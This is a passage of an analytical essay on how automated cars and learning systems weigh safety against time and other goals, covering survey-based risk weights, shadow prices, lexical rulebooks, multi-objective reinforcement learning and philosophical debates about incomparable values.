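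For his thesis, Geisslinger ran an online survey in which people answered nine questions about two unnamed people at risk. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the second unhurt. Option B gave the first person a 70 percent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 percent chance of a harm of 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both options, so the answer shows whether someone cares more about spreading risk equally, which favours B, or about limiting the greatest harm, which favours A. The survey didn't mention cars, and respondents were not to imagine themselves as either person. Geisslinger took this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choose fair rules when they don't know which position they will occupy.

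Geisslinger kept the answers of 247 people, mostly German men in their twenties. On average they gave a weight of 53.5 percent to total risk, 34.7 percent to the worst-off and 11.7 percent to equality. For 81 percent of them, some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers, whereas random answering would have produced a fit for about 7 percent. This is good evidence that the principles describe how people think about such questions. But the individual weights varied widely, and Geisslinger accepts that the average is a compromise and doesn't show that people agree. He suggests that future surveys ask people which settings they could accept, even if they would have chosen differently.

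The survey weights also mean something different inside the car. In the question above, the greatest harms of 0.6 and 1.0 entered the calculation unchanged, so the exponent γ was 1. On the road, collision probabilities are tiny, and a raw harm of 0.6 would far outweigh the other terms. Geisslinger therefore chose γ by trial to shrink the harm term to a similar size. Raising γ also widens the relative gap between harms. With γ at 1, a harm of 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as a harm of 0.6, but with γ at 10 it counts 58 times as much. How strongly the car protects the worst-off therefore depends on γ as well as on the 34.7 percent.

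More importantly, nobody asked the respondents how much risk they would accept to arrive sooner, only how to divide risk between people. Geisslinger set the weights for risk and speed by experiment while building a basic version of the planner, and kept them fixed in every test. The exchange rate between risk and speed may matter more than the principles for dividing risk. Going from no weight on risk to the ethical planner cut total harm by 13.47, while going from the selfish planner to the ethical one cut it by 0.33.

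The mobility term also differs from the value of travel time. It measures the gap between actual and target speed regardless of who is on board, so the planner would accept the same risks to maintain speed in an empty car as in a full one. The tested version has no term for emissions.

### Discounting the risk to people at fault

The responsibility term reduces the weight on the risk to someone who has helped to cause the danger. For each road user, the planner works out the area they could reach by moving legally. If a cyclist runs a red light and a collision would happen outside her area, the planner treats her as responsible and gives her a value of r between 0 and 1. When this term is combined with the term for total risk, her risk R counts as (1 − r)R, so an r of 0.5 halves its weight. Drivers always get a small r because their vehicles bring most of the danger to the road.

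Geisslinger and colleagues argue that without such a discount, people might step in front of automated cars on purpose, knowing the cars will stop. They keep r below 1 so that nobody's risk stops counting. But they leave its values to future research, and they acknowledge that a car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. The car can also assign responsibility to the wrong person, such as a driver who seems to break the rules for no reason but is swerving to avoid something hidden from the car's sensors.

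Another problem with the preprint's formula was that it subtracted the whole of J_R without dividing by the number of road users, n. With four road users and r at 0.5, the responsible person's risk would enter the first and last terms as 0.25R − 0.5R, so the car could lower its cost by putting that person in more danger. In the thesis, Geisslinger warns of this and divides by n to prevent it.

That correction doesn't fully work once the equality term is included. Suppose the automated car's passenger faces a risk of 9 per million, and a lorry driver who has run a red light faces a risk of either 1 or 3 per million, depending on the trajectory. Suppose also that the lorry driver's r is 0.8 and the greatest harm is the same in both cases. With the survey weights, the other terms come to 3.40 when his risk is 1 and 3.26 when it is 3. The planner would select the trajectory that triples his risk,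 although nobody gains, because it makes the two risks more equal. A designer could prevent this by rejecting any trajectory that is worse for someone and better for no one.

### What companies have made public

The university has published the Munich planner's code as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, so anyone can examine and run it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their cost functions private, although some figures appear in patents. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent about a car stuck behind a lorry that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car can move into the next lane to see better, and the table lists a penalty for each thing that could go wrong.

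| Event | Size of penalty | Probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Being hit by the lorry | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Losing the camera's present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Taken literally, these numbers make hitting one pedestrian as bad as disrupting 2,000 right turns. The car would accept up to a 1 in 2,000 risk of hitting a pedestrian to avoid disrupting a right turn. Goodall stresses that the penalties are examples and may not match those in any real car. Still, the table shows how easily an ordinary-looking list of penalties can imply an exchange rate that few people would accept.

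Waymo and Cruise have published reports on their approach to safety, mostly voluntarily. Geisslinger proposes requiring companies to disclose how their software meets ethical requirements, though he recognises that full disclosure could give valuable information to competitors. As an alternative, he suggests testing how cars behave in set scenarios, which would let companies keep their code secret.

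Such tests would need careful design, because a selfish car could pass a short driving test. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners usually choose almost the same trajectory, and that the difference in who gets hurt appears only over many scenarios. Regulators could run thousands of simulations, or look for situations in which the principles lead to clearly different trajectories. In some of his scenarios, different principles led to positions more than ten metres apart after two seconds.

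## Systems that keep the goals apart

Some designers try to avoid putting safety, speed and emissions on one scale. They can set limits that the planner must not exceed, or rank the effects so that a lower-ranked effect matters only when options tie on all the higher-ranked ones. They can also have the planner find the best available trade-offs and leave a person to choose. These designs remove the explicit exchange rate from the formula, but the system's behaviour usually still implies one.

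### Options that a weighted sum never picks

Suppose a car can make a trip in three ways, each scored from 0 to 10 on speed and on safety.

| Option | Speed | Safety | Equal weights | 70% weight on speed | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 3.16 |
| Crawling | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3.16 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three options are on the Pareto front, so switching from one to another improves one attribute only by worsening the other. But the moderate option never has the highest weighted sum. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, racing scores 10w, crawling scores 10(1 − w) and the moderate option always scores 4. One of the weights must be at least a half, so either racing or crawling scores at least 5.

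On a graph, the moderate option lies in a dent below the straight line between the other two. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no set of linear weights favours the options in such a dent.

Adding the square roots of the scores does pick the moderate option, because the first few points on each attribute then count for more than the last few. This method still produces a single total, so the problem is the fixed exchange rate, not the use of one total.

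Another way to get a single number is to score each option by its larger shortfall from a perfect 10. That shortfall is 10 for racing, 10 for crawling and 6 for the moderate option, so the moderate option wins. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a smoothed version of this rule to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. By varying the weights on the shortfalls, a designer can reach every point on the Pareto front of the policies that meet the safety limits.

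It is less clear that the moderate option should win. A car that drove very fast on half its trips and very slowly on the others would average 5 on both attributes, which is better than 4 on both. If safety means a small probability of death, expected deaths depend only on the average, so it is right to reject the moderate option, as the weighted sum does. Delays don't average out in the same way, because a passenger who misses a flight on Monday gains little from arriving early on Tuesday.

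### Limits and their hidden prices

Engineers often control vehicles by minimising a weighted sum of costs, as the Munich planner does. Gerdes and Thornton describe this approach in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, but they doubt that engineers can use it to decide whom a car should put at risk. A car that minimised total harm might sacrifice its own passengers, which its owner would probably object to. One that mainly protected its passengers might give little weight to pedestrians, because hitting a pedestrian usually hurts the people inside less than hitting another vehicle does. Gerdes and Thornton also extend Goodall's example of the motorcyclist with a helmet. A car could aim for the sturdier of two vehicles, depriving its driver of the protection they paid for. Sensors may also miss details needed to predict injuries, such as a person's posture. They conclude that a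 purely consequentialist approach with a single cost function "seems infeasible".

That claim is too strong, since the Munich planner does calculate such a cost, and avoids the helmet problem by leaving helmets out of the calculation. Sensor errors also affect limits, because a car has to detect a pedestrian before it can obey a rule against hitting her. But a limit needs less information, because the car doesn't have to estimate how badly she would be hurt.

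Gerdes and Thornton therefore treat some duties as limits and others as costs. A duty not to hit people can rule out a path altogether, while jerky steering and passenger discomfort add to a path's total cost. Designers can weight the costs to suit the vehicle's role, for instance by making comfort count for more in a taxi.

A limit seems to avoid pricing safety, but it implies a price, which economists call the shadow price: the amount by which the best achievable result would improve if the limit were slightly looser. Suppose a 20-kilometre trip takes 1,200 ÷ v minutes at v kilometres per hour, and the risk of a death is v² ÷ 800 in 10 million. If the designer limits the risk, R, to 2 in 10 million, the car drives at 40 kilometres per hour and arrives in 30 minutes. The fastest time allowed by a limit of R is

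T = 42.4 ÷ √R

and its rate of change gives the shadow price:

shadow price = T ÷ 2R = 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 minutes for each 1 in 10 million

This is 75 million minutes, or about 143 years, per expected death. At the US transport department's $21.80 an hour, that is about $27 million for a lone passenger, twice the department's value of a statistical life. A planner with no risk limit that counted each 1-in-10-million risk of death as 7.5 minutes of travel time would drive this trip at exactly the same speed.

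The shadow price changes with the trip, even when the limit stays the same. If the trip were twice as long and equally dangerous per kilometre, the car would have to slow to 28 kilometres per hour, and the shadow price would be about 21 minutes, or $77 million per death. Loosening the limit on the long trip by 0.1 in 10 million would save about 2 minutes, while tightening it on the short trip by the same amount would add about 0.8 minutes. People would face the same total risk and spend less time travelling. A limit per kilometre would fix this case, but the shadow price would still differ between busy and quiet roads.

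Where the limit has no effect, the shadow price is zero. If the law already held the car to 30 kilometres per hour, the risk would be about 1.1 in 10 million, and the car would not slow down any further to reduce it. The Munich planner avoids this by also penalising risk below its limit.

Limits on averages can also conflict with expected utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an abstract example. The same conflict can arise for a fleet that must keep its average risk at or below 2 in 10 million.

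| Trips | Average risk per 10 million | Average time | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the slow road | 2 | 30 minutes | Yes |
| All on the fast road | 3 | 24 minutes | No |
| Half slow road, half quiet road | 1.5 | 35 minutes | Yes |
| Half fast road, half quiet road | 2 | 32 minutes | Yes |

The fleet prefers the slow road to the fast one, but reverses this preference when half the trips go by a quiet road that takes 40 minutes and has a risk of 1 in 10 million. No utility function gives both answers when the scores are averaged, because the quiet road adds the same amount to each side. The reversal makes sense to someone who thinks of the risk limit as a budget, but it is harder to justify to a pedestrian on the fast road, whose risk does not fall when other cars take the quiet road.

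### Ranking the effects

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. The commission gave human life the highest priority when a dangerous situation is unavoidable, so cars must be programmed to accept harm to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. It prohibited distinctions between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

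The first part is a lexical priority, like the rule about serious harm in the Dutch study. This priority differs sharply from a price when injuries are minor. Under the US transport department's fraction, a minor injury is worth $41,000, so a car using that price would cause a minor injury rather than destroy a $60,000 sculpture. Under the German ranking, the car would hit the sculpture, and most people would probably agree with that choice. The ranking is harder to defend if it also covers tiny risks of injury. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a minor injury is worth about $4 at the US price, but a car following a strict ranking would wreck the sculpture to avoid it.

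*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more detailed ranking, called a rulebook, built by engineers at nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule about harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The rules have priorities, and outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that y violates more.

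If a self-driving car's rule against collisions ranks above its rule against crossing a double line, the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle. No outcome is forbidden outright, so the car can still choose when every option breaks a rule. A planner with strict limits would need a separate fallback for that case.

In one simulation, the car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards it. It needs nearly 13 metres to stop. If it treats all collisions alike, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If it gives priority to avoiding collisions that would be its own fault, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. Under this second ranking, the car crashes harder to avoid blame. Placing a rule against harming people above both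 collision rules could prevent this when someone would be hurt.

A rulebook can leave some rules unranked. Suppose a car can pass a stationary vehicle closely within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to give it more room. If clearance and lane keeping are unranked relative to each other, neither path ranks above the other. Regulators could leave such details open, but the car must do something, so developers add priorities until the ranking is complete. They can also give two rules the same rank and add their violations using positive weights, which sets an exchange rate between those two rules.

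Censi and colleagues reported about 15 rules in use and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They thought that public debate and regulation should settle the rules on safety and liability. Ranking a dozen groups is demanding, though, because placing one group above another means that no gain in the lower group, however large, can outweigh a loss in the higher one.

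### Why the car stays parked

Under strict lexical priority, the smallest gain in safety outweighs any delay. A car would take a three-hour detour to reduce the risk of a death by 1 in a trillion. Not driving at all would satisfy the rule even better, because a parked car is very unlikely to hit anyone.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. They ranked its goals in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Strict ranking could make the car stand still to gain a negligible amount of clearance, so they added a tolerance, which treats two actions as equal on a goal if their scores differ by less than a set amount.

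| Traffic density | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranking | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 82% | 25% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 68% | 47% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 64% | 54% | 35% |

The ranked version did better at every density, but much of its advantage depended on the tolerance. Doubling the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4 cut its success rate in the densest traffic from 64 to 46 percent, below the 50 percent of a larger weighted-sum system that the researchers also tested. A car that crashes in a third of its attempts is far from ready for the road, so the results are mainly evidence about how to train such systems.

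A tolerance also brings back an exchange rate between safety and time. Suppose a planner ignores differences in the risk of death of up to 1 in 10 million. It will accept that much extra risk to save one second, which values an expected death at 10 million seconds, or 116 days. It will refuse an extra risk of 1.1 in 10 million to save an hour, which implies a value above 1,000 years. So even if the designer ranked safety first in the belief that no amount of time is worth a life, the tolerance lets the car trade lives for seconds when each risk is small enough.

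Tolerances can make choices inconsistent as well. Take three roads and the same tolerance of 1 in 10 million.

| Road | Risk per 10 million | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 30 minutes |
| B | 1.8 | 27 minutes |
| C | 2.6 | 24 minutes |

B beats A and C beats B, because the faster road wins when the difference in risk is too small to count. But A beats C, because their risks differ by 1.6, which is large enough to count. This is a cycle, like the one with the cars judged on speed, safety and looks.

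The planner can avoid the cycle by first discarding every road whose risk exceeds the lowest by more than the tolerance. With all three roads open, it discards C and takes B. But if A closes, C's risk is within the tolerance of B's, so the car switches from B to the more dangerous C, even though it was not going to use A.

Rulebooks can put the threshold inside a rule. Censi and colleagues measure the violation of a clearance rule as the required distance minus the actual distance, or 0 if the car leaves enough room. If the required distance is 1.5 metres, passing a van at 1.6 metres is as good as passing it at 3, so the car can make progress instead of leaving more room. They suggest learning the distance from data on local driving. The habits of local drivers, who may be in a hurry, would then determine how much safety the car gives up for progress.

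### Why no number can represent a strict ranking

A lexical ranking over continuous attributes is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954, and Vamplew and colleagues use his result to argue against single-number rewards.

Suppose there were such a function, u, for a car that puts risk first and time second. At every level of risk r, a 24-minute trip is better than a 30-minute one, so there is a gap between the scores u(r, 30) and u(r, 24). Gaps for different levels of risk cannot overlap, because every trip with a lower risk must score higher than every trip with a higher one. Each gap contains a fraction, such as 3/7 or 22/5, so every level of risk has a fraction of its own. But a numbered list can include every fraction, and no such list can include every level of risk on a continuous scale. There are therefore too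 few fractions for each level to have its own, so u cannot exist.

The proof matters less for a real car, whose computer stores a limited number of digits. If the car records risk in steps of 1 in a billion and no trip lasts more than 1,000 minutes, adding 1,001 minutes to the travel time for each step of risk reproduces the safety-first ranking exactly. In this weighted sum, one expected death counts as much as about 1.9 million years of travel. Few people who favour putting safety first would defend that figure, which suggests that most of them want safety to have a high weight rather than absolute priority.

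### Leaving the choice until later

A planner can discard some options without any exchange rate. If a third road took 31 minutes, emitted 2.6 kilograms of CO2 and had a risk of 2 in 10 million, the original slow road would be at least as good on every measure and better on time and emissions, so the planner could rule out the third road. But the fast and slow roads both stay on the Pareto front, and someone still has to choose between them.

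Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology and the truck maker Volvo, used this approach in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*. They trained one simulated lorry to adjust its driving to the weights it receives for safety, driver cost and energy cost. An operator can change the weights after training, for example when wages or electricity prices change. The researchers then ran the lorry with 500 sets of weights and kept the results that no other result beat on both costs.

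Higher speeds save the driver's time but use more energy. The researchers calculated that the cheapest steady speed is 24.04 metres per second, or about 87 kilometres per hour, at which a three-kilometre trip costs €3.68. On an empty road, the trained lorry's costs closely matched the calculated curve. Since time and energy are both already priced in euros, an operator who only wants to save money has little to decide. The range of trade-offs is more useful to an operator who expects prices to change or cares about energy for reasons other than cost.

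The researchers kept safety out of the trade-off by excluding every policy that had a collision, because a lorry that crashes early uses little energy and driver time, which makes its costs look low. They also blocked lane changes without enough room. But they tested each set of weights on only five trips, and a policy that crashes on 13 percent of trips has an even chance of completing five without a collision. Their method also uses linear weights, so it isn't designed to find trade-offs where the Pareto front (the set of best available trade-offs) curves inward.

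*Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses recorded driving to score automated vehicles at each moment on safety, efficiency and interaction with other road users. Only 43 moments, or 0.23 percent, were on the Pareto front. Those moments averaged 0.92 for safety and 0.94 for efficiency, against 0.76 and 0.80 for the rest. A car in a crowded street cannot match the scores of one on an empty road, so these figures don't show that the cars could nearly always have been both safer and quicker. A fair test would compare the options open to a car at the same moment.

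Someone must also be available to choose. A person can pick a route before setting off, but not a new trajectory ten times a second. Vamplew and colleagues propose that a system first compute good policies for many possible preferences, then use the one that fits its current instructions. People review the results and change the instructions or the list of goals when something goes wrong. If the system is unsure about a trade-off, it should ask a person or shut down safely. In their example, a parrot escapes in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. Shutting down may be reasonable there, but a car that stops in fast traffic creates a new danger.

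In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that systems negotiate while they operate. They imagine a drone that monitors the environment. Within the fixed limits of aviation law, it adjusts its flights to the wishes of residents, conservation agencies and its operator, without merging privacy, data quality and disturbance to wildlife into one utility function. This is a research agenda, and they have not built such a system. They recognise that some affected people cannot take part, and neither can the wildlife. Any agreement would also imply exchange rates. For example, residents who accept two more flights a week in return for blurred images have themselves chosen to trade quiet for privacy.

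### Whether one reward is enough

Researchers in reinforcement learning have argued about single totals more generally. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One simple goal can require many abilities in a complicated world. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and protect them from thieves. The paper adds that a single reward can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives.

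Vamplew and colleagues replied that animals and people pursue several goals that do not reduce to one. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so the exchange rate between them changes. They also cited the options that linear weights miss and the rankings that no number can represent. But changing exchange rates are weak evidence against a single total, since a utility function can depend on how hungry the animal is, just as the square roots depend on how much speed and safety the car already has.

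Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the system usually receives its reward step by step. Suppose each half of a trip can be fast, for 5 points of speed, or careful, for 5 points of safety. Adding the square roots of the trip's total speed and total safety gives 3.16 for two fast halves and 4.47 for one fast half and one careful half. Taking the square roots within each half and then adding them gives 4.47 for both trips. The car can learn to prefer the mixed trip only if the reward for the second half depends on what it did in the first.

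A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and it cannot express some goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves this and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a Markov reward can express a given task. In one of its examples, as Bowling and colleagues retell it, there are two situations with the same two actions, and the goal is to take a different action in each situation. If a Markov reward makes both ways of doing this optimal, then each action is optimal in each situation, so taking the same action in both is optimal too.

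Bowling and colleagues identified exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy independence, the condition that the fleet's limit broke. The fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but by a factor that depends only on that step. If a goal meets only the first four conditions, a single reward can still express it if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. For the two-part trip, after a fast first half, such a reward would be 0.93 for another fast half and 2.24 for a careful one.

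Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that Markovian rewards cannot express most multi-objective, risk-sensitive or "modal" tasks. Modal tasks concern what the system could do as well as what it does. A requirement that a robot always be able to return to its base is modal, because the robot may satisfy it without going back. "Most" here refers to all the tasks that can be defined mathematically, so the result may have little bearing on the tasks designers actually set.

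These results do not refute Silver and colleagues, who distinguish their claim from the older hypothesis that rewards can express every goal. A squirrel could develop intelligence by pursuing one reward even if some goals cannot be expressed as rewards. The results matter more to the designer of a car, who starts with a specific goal and needs the car to pursue it.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate goals make a system safer and easier to correct. Silver and colleagues imagine a system that earns a point for each round pebble it collects, and learns to use tools and set up a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues think a powerful system with only this goal could be dangerous, and would have it consider safety and ethics too. That helps only if designers know which concerns to include, and if they do, they can also include them in a single total. Vamplew and colleagues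 accept that separate goals would not guarantee control over a system much more capable than people.

Their argument about explanation is better. After an accident, engineers with separate scores for harm, time and energy can see which trade-off the car made and what it would have done under a different one. If the car learned from one combined reward, they can find out little more than that its action scored highest. But a planner can record each score before adding them up, as the Munich planner could. Designers can therefore get this benefit by measuring the effects separately, whether or not they combine the scores afterwards.

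Continuity, independence and the condition about time concern how preferences fit together, while completeness requires that any two outcomes be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable outcomes, and suggests that researchers consider other ways to describe what a system should do.

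## Whether all goods can be compared and added up

A single score ranks every pair of outcomes, so it misleads if some pairs have no ranking. It also lets enough small gains outweigh any loss. Philosophers dispute both features, and a person can accept one without the other. For instance, someone may think that a delay is always less bad than a death but deny that any number of delays could be as bad as a death.

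### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, any improvement to the legal career would make it the better one, and a slightly higher salary doesn't seem to do that.

Chang (2002) sets out the argument in general form in *The Possibility of Parity*. Let A be a career in law, B a career in philosophy, and A+ the same legal career with an extra $1,000.

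1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A must also be better than whatever is exactly as good as A. Likewise, if neither career is better, a utility function must give both the same score, say 70. If the extra $1,000 raises the legal career to 70.1, the function ranks the better-paid legal career above philosophy, which contradicts the third premise.

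One objection is that one career really is slightly better and we can't tell which. Chang replies with cases where the person seems to have all the relevant facts. A woman who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. The reply is weaker for careers, since nobody can live both lives and compare them.

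Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. It starts with a legal career that pays so badly that it is worse than the career in philosophy, and raises the salary a dollar at a time until the legal career is better. If no single dollar can turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two can't be equal at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one, contrary to the assumption.

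Someone who thinks all careers are comparable can reply that one particular dollar does tip the balance, though nobody can know which. That is odd but not absurd. Some philosophers likewise think that one particular hair separates bald men from the rest, though nobody can know which.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison between their values holds. A person may reasonably choose either.

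Chang thinks they may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and gets slightly worse in one respect at each step, until it reaches a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that such a small change can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Working back up the series one step at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

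Chang accepts that a small change can sometimes determine whether two things are comparable. Suppose one state of society is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If two people have wellbeing of 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in the other, this rule can't rank the states. If the 9 in the second state rises to 10, that state becomes better. Chang therefore limits her principle to cases where we can balance one consideration against another. But anyone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable will deny that theirs is such a case.

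Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", just as the paradox of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap". Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to leave something that isn't a heap, yet removing enough grains one at a time does.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that vagueness explains all the hard cases. Like "bald", "better" has borderline cases, and we could make it precise in many ways, which he calls sharpenings. Law is definitely better than philosophy only if it is better on every sharpening. This accounts for the third premise, because if law is better on some sharpenings and philosophy on others, an extra $1,000 may change the result on a few without making law better on all.

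Broome once relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who likes to holiday in large countries but otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. It is definitely false that Ireland is better than France, and neither definitely true nor definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome finds the case contrived, but now puts more weight on what happens when people make several choices in a row.

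### What a single score can represent

If two careers are incomparable, no pair of scores describes them correctly. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* explains that we can't give each item a number for its place in the ranking, because it has no such place. Careers that are on a par cause the same difficulty, because one score must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other.

Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that overlapping ranges of scores cannot represent parity, and gives a mathematical proof. Suppose a legal career scores 60 to 80 and a career in philosophy scores 62 to 78. Because the ranges overlap, the two would count as on a par. But the same legal career with an extra $1,000 might score 60.1 to 80.1. That range overlaps with the original legal career's, so these two would also count as on a par, although the one with the extra money is plainly better.

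Vagueness is easier to accommodate, because each sharpening (each way of making the values precise) ranks all the options and so can have its own utility function. A designer who writes down one function has picked one sharpening. That function is more precise than the values themselves, though picking it isn't a mistake. In the first example of the two roads, the car's choice changed when a death counted for 50 million minutes of travel. If it is vague whether the right figure is 30 million or 60 million, neither road is definitely better, but scores of −42 and −43 don't show this.

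A designer could instead score the roads with the whole range of weights, and call one road better only if it scores higher with every weight. The same method works if the roads are incomparable, and it still ranks a legal career with an extra $1,000 above the same career without it. The dispute between Raz and Broome therefore makes little practical difference to a single choice.

### Two reasonable choices and a worse outcome

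It matters more over a series of choices. Broome adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother or join the Free French Forces in Britain. Suppose that on Monday the student can stay or travel by a fairly safe route. Neither is better, and he stays. By Tuesday the safe route has closed, and he can stay or travel by a more dangerous one. Again neither seems better, and this time he leaves. Each choice looks permissible, but he has taken the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

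The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a musician whose choices between careers resemble those of the car buyer with circular preferences. She too ends up where she started, with less money.

One reply is that a successful career takes commitment, so someone who keeps switching has missed what made either career worth choosing. Chang adds that when options are on a par, committing to one gives a person a new reason to stay with it. Broome points out that people often choose without committing in this way, and that they can reconsider overnight.

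Broome thinks vagueness explains the student's mistake better. The safe route is better than the dangerous one on every sharpening, so on each sharpening either the safe route is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous route. The student therefore definitely chose wrongly at least once, even if nobody can say on which day. This explains what went wrong but gives the student little guidance on Tuesday, and Broome denies that Monday's choice obliges the student to stay.

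A single score would prevent the sequence because it keeps the options in a fixed order. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option already turned down would also prevent it. Following that rule requires remembering which options were turned down, but it doesn't require staying and leaving to be comparable. The student's story is therefore a reason to be consistent over time. A designer could adopt a single score for that reason alone, without believing that all goods have a common measure.

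The philosopher Caspar Hare raises a related problem about chance. Suppose a coin toss will decide someone's career, and she can choose between two gambles.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Law with an extra $1,000 | Philosophy with an extra $1,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Philosophy | Law |

Hare would take gamble 1, which guarantees the extra money. But whichever way the coin lands, gamble 1's result isn't better than gamble 2's, because $1,000 isn't enough to make either career better than the other. Someone who compares the gambles' results for heads, and then for tails, has no reason to prefer gamble 1. Averaging the scores favours gamble 1 on every sharpening, so this case also supports Broome.

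### Pricing the wrong kind of good

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to a common scale for a different reason. She holds that valuing something means having a favourable attitude towards it that stands up to reflection, and that different goods deserve different attitudes. For example, we use a tool, admire a painting and love a friend. A price suits things that we use and exchange, so on her view someone who prices a friendship values it in the wrong way, however high the price.

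In one of Anderson's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks the woman should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, not which relationship is worth more. If comparing the relationships' overall worth serves no practical purpose, Anderson says, there is no truth about which is worth more.

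Raz makes a similar point about money. If a stranger offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you would probably be offended. Raz thinks that part of being capable of companionship is refusing to measure it against money. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more than any sum, because that would mean everyone who gave it up for money was acting against reason. Chang objects that, on Raz's account, social convention determines which goods we can compare.

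The usual defence of pricing is that a price can help people make a decision without measuring what a thing is worth. A mother who takes out $500,000 of life insurance is deciding how much to spend on premiums, not estimating how much her children value her. Similarly, officials can use the value of a statistical life to choose between two railway crossings without taking a view on what a passenger is worth. Chang also replies to Anderson that people sometimes have to compare the goods she would leave uncompared. For example, a city that has money for either a clinic or a museum has to compare the two.

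This defence works best when people use the price only to choose which protection to buy. It is less convincing when they use it to allow harm to someone who never agreed to it, like the pedestrian on the fast road. Anderson's complaint still applies in those cases.

### Experiments on trading lives for money

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people react when someone makes such a trade. In one experiment, 228 participants each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages a hospital's resources. In half the versions, he could save either Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or another sick child. In the others, he could either save Johnny or keep $1 million for the hospital's other needs. The versions also differed in what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

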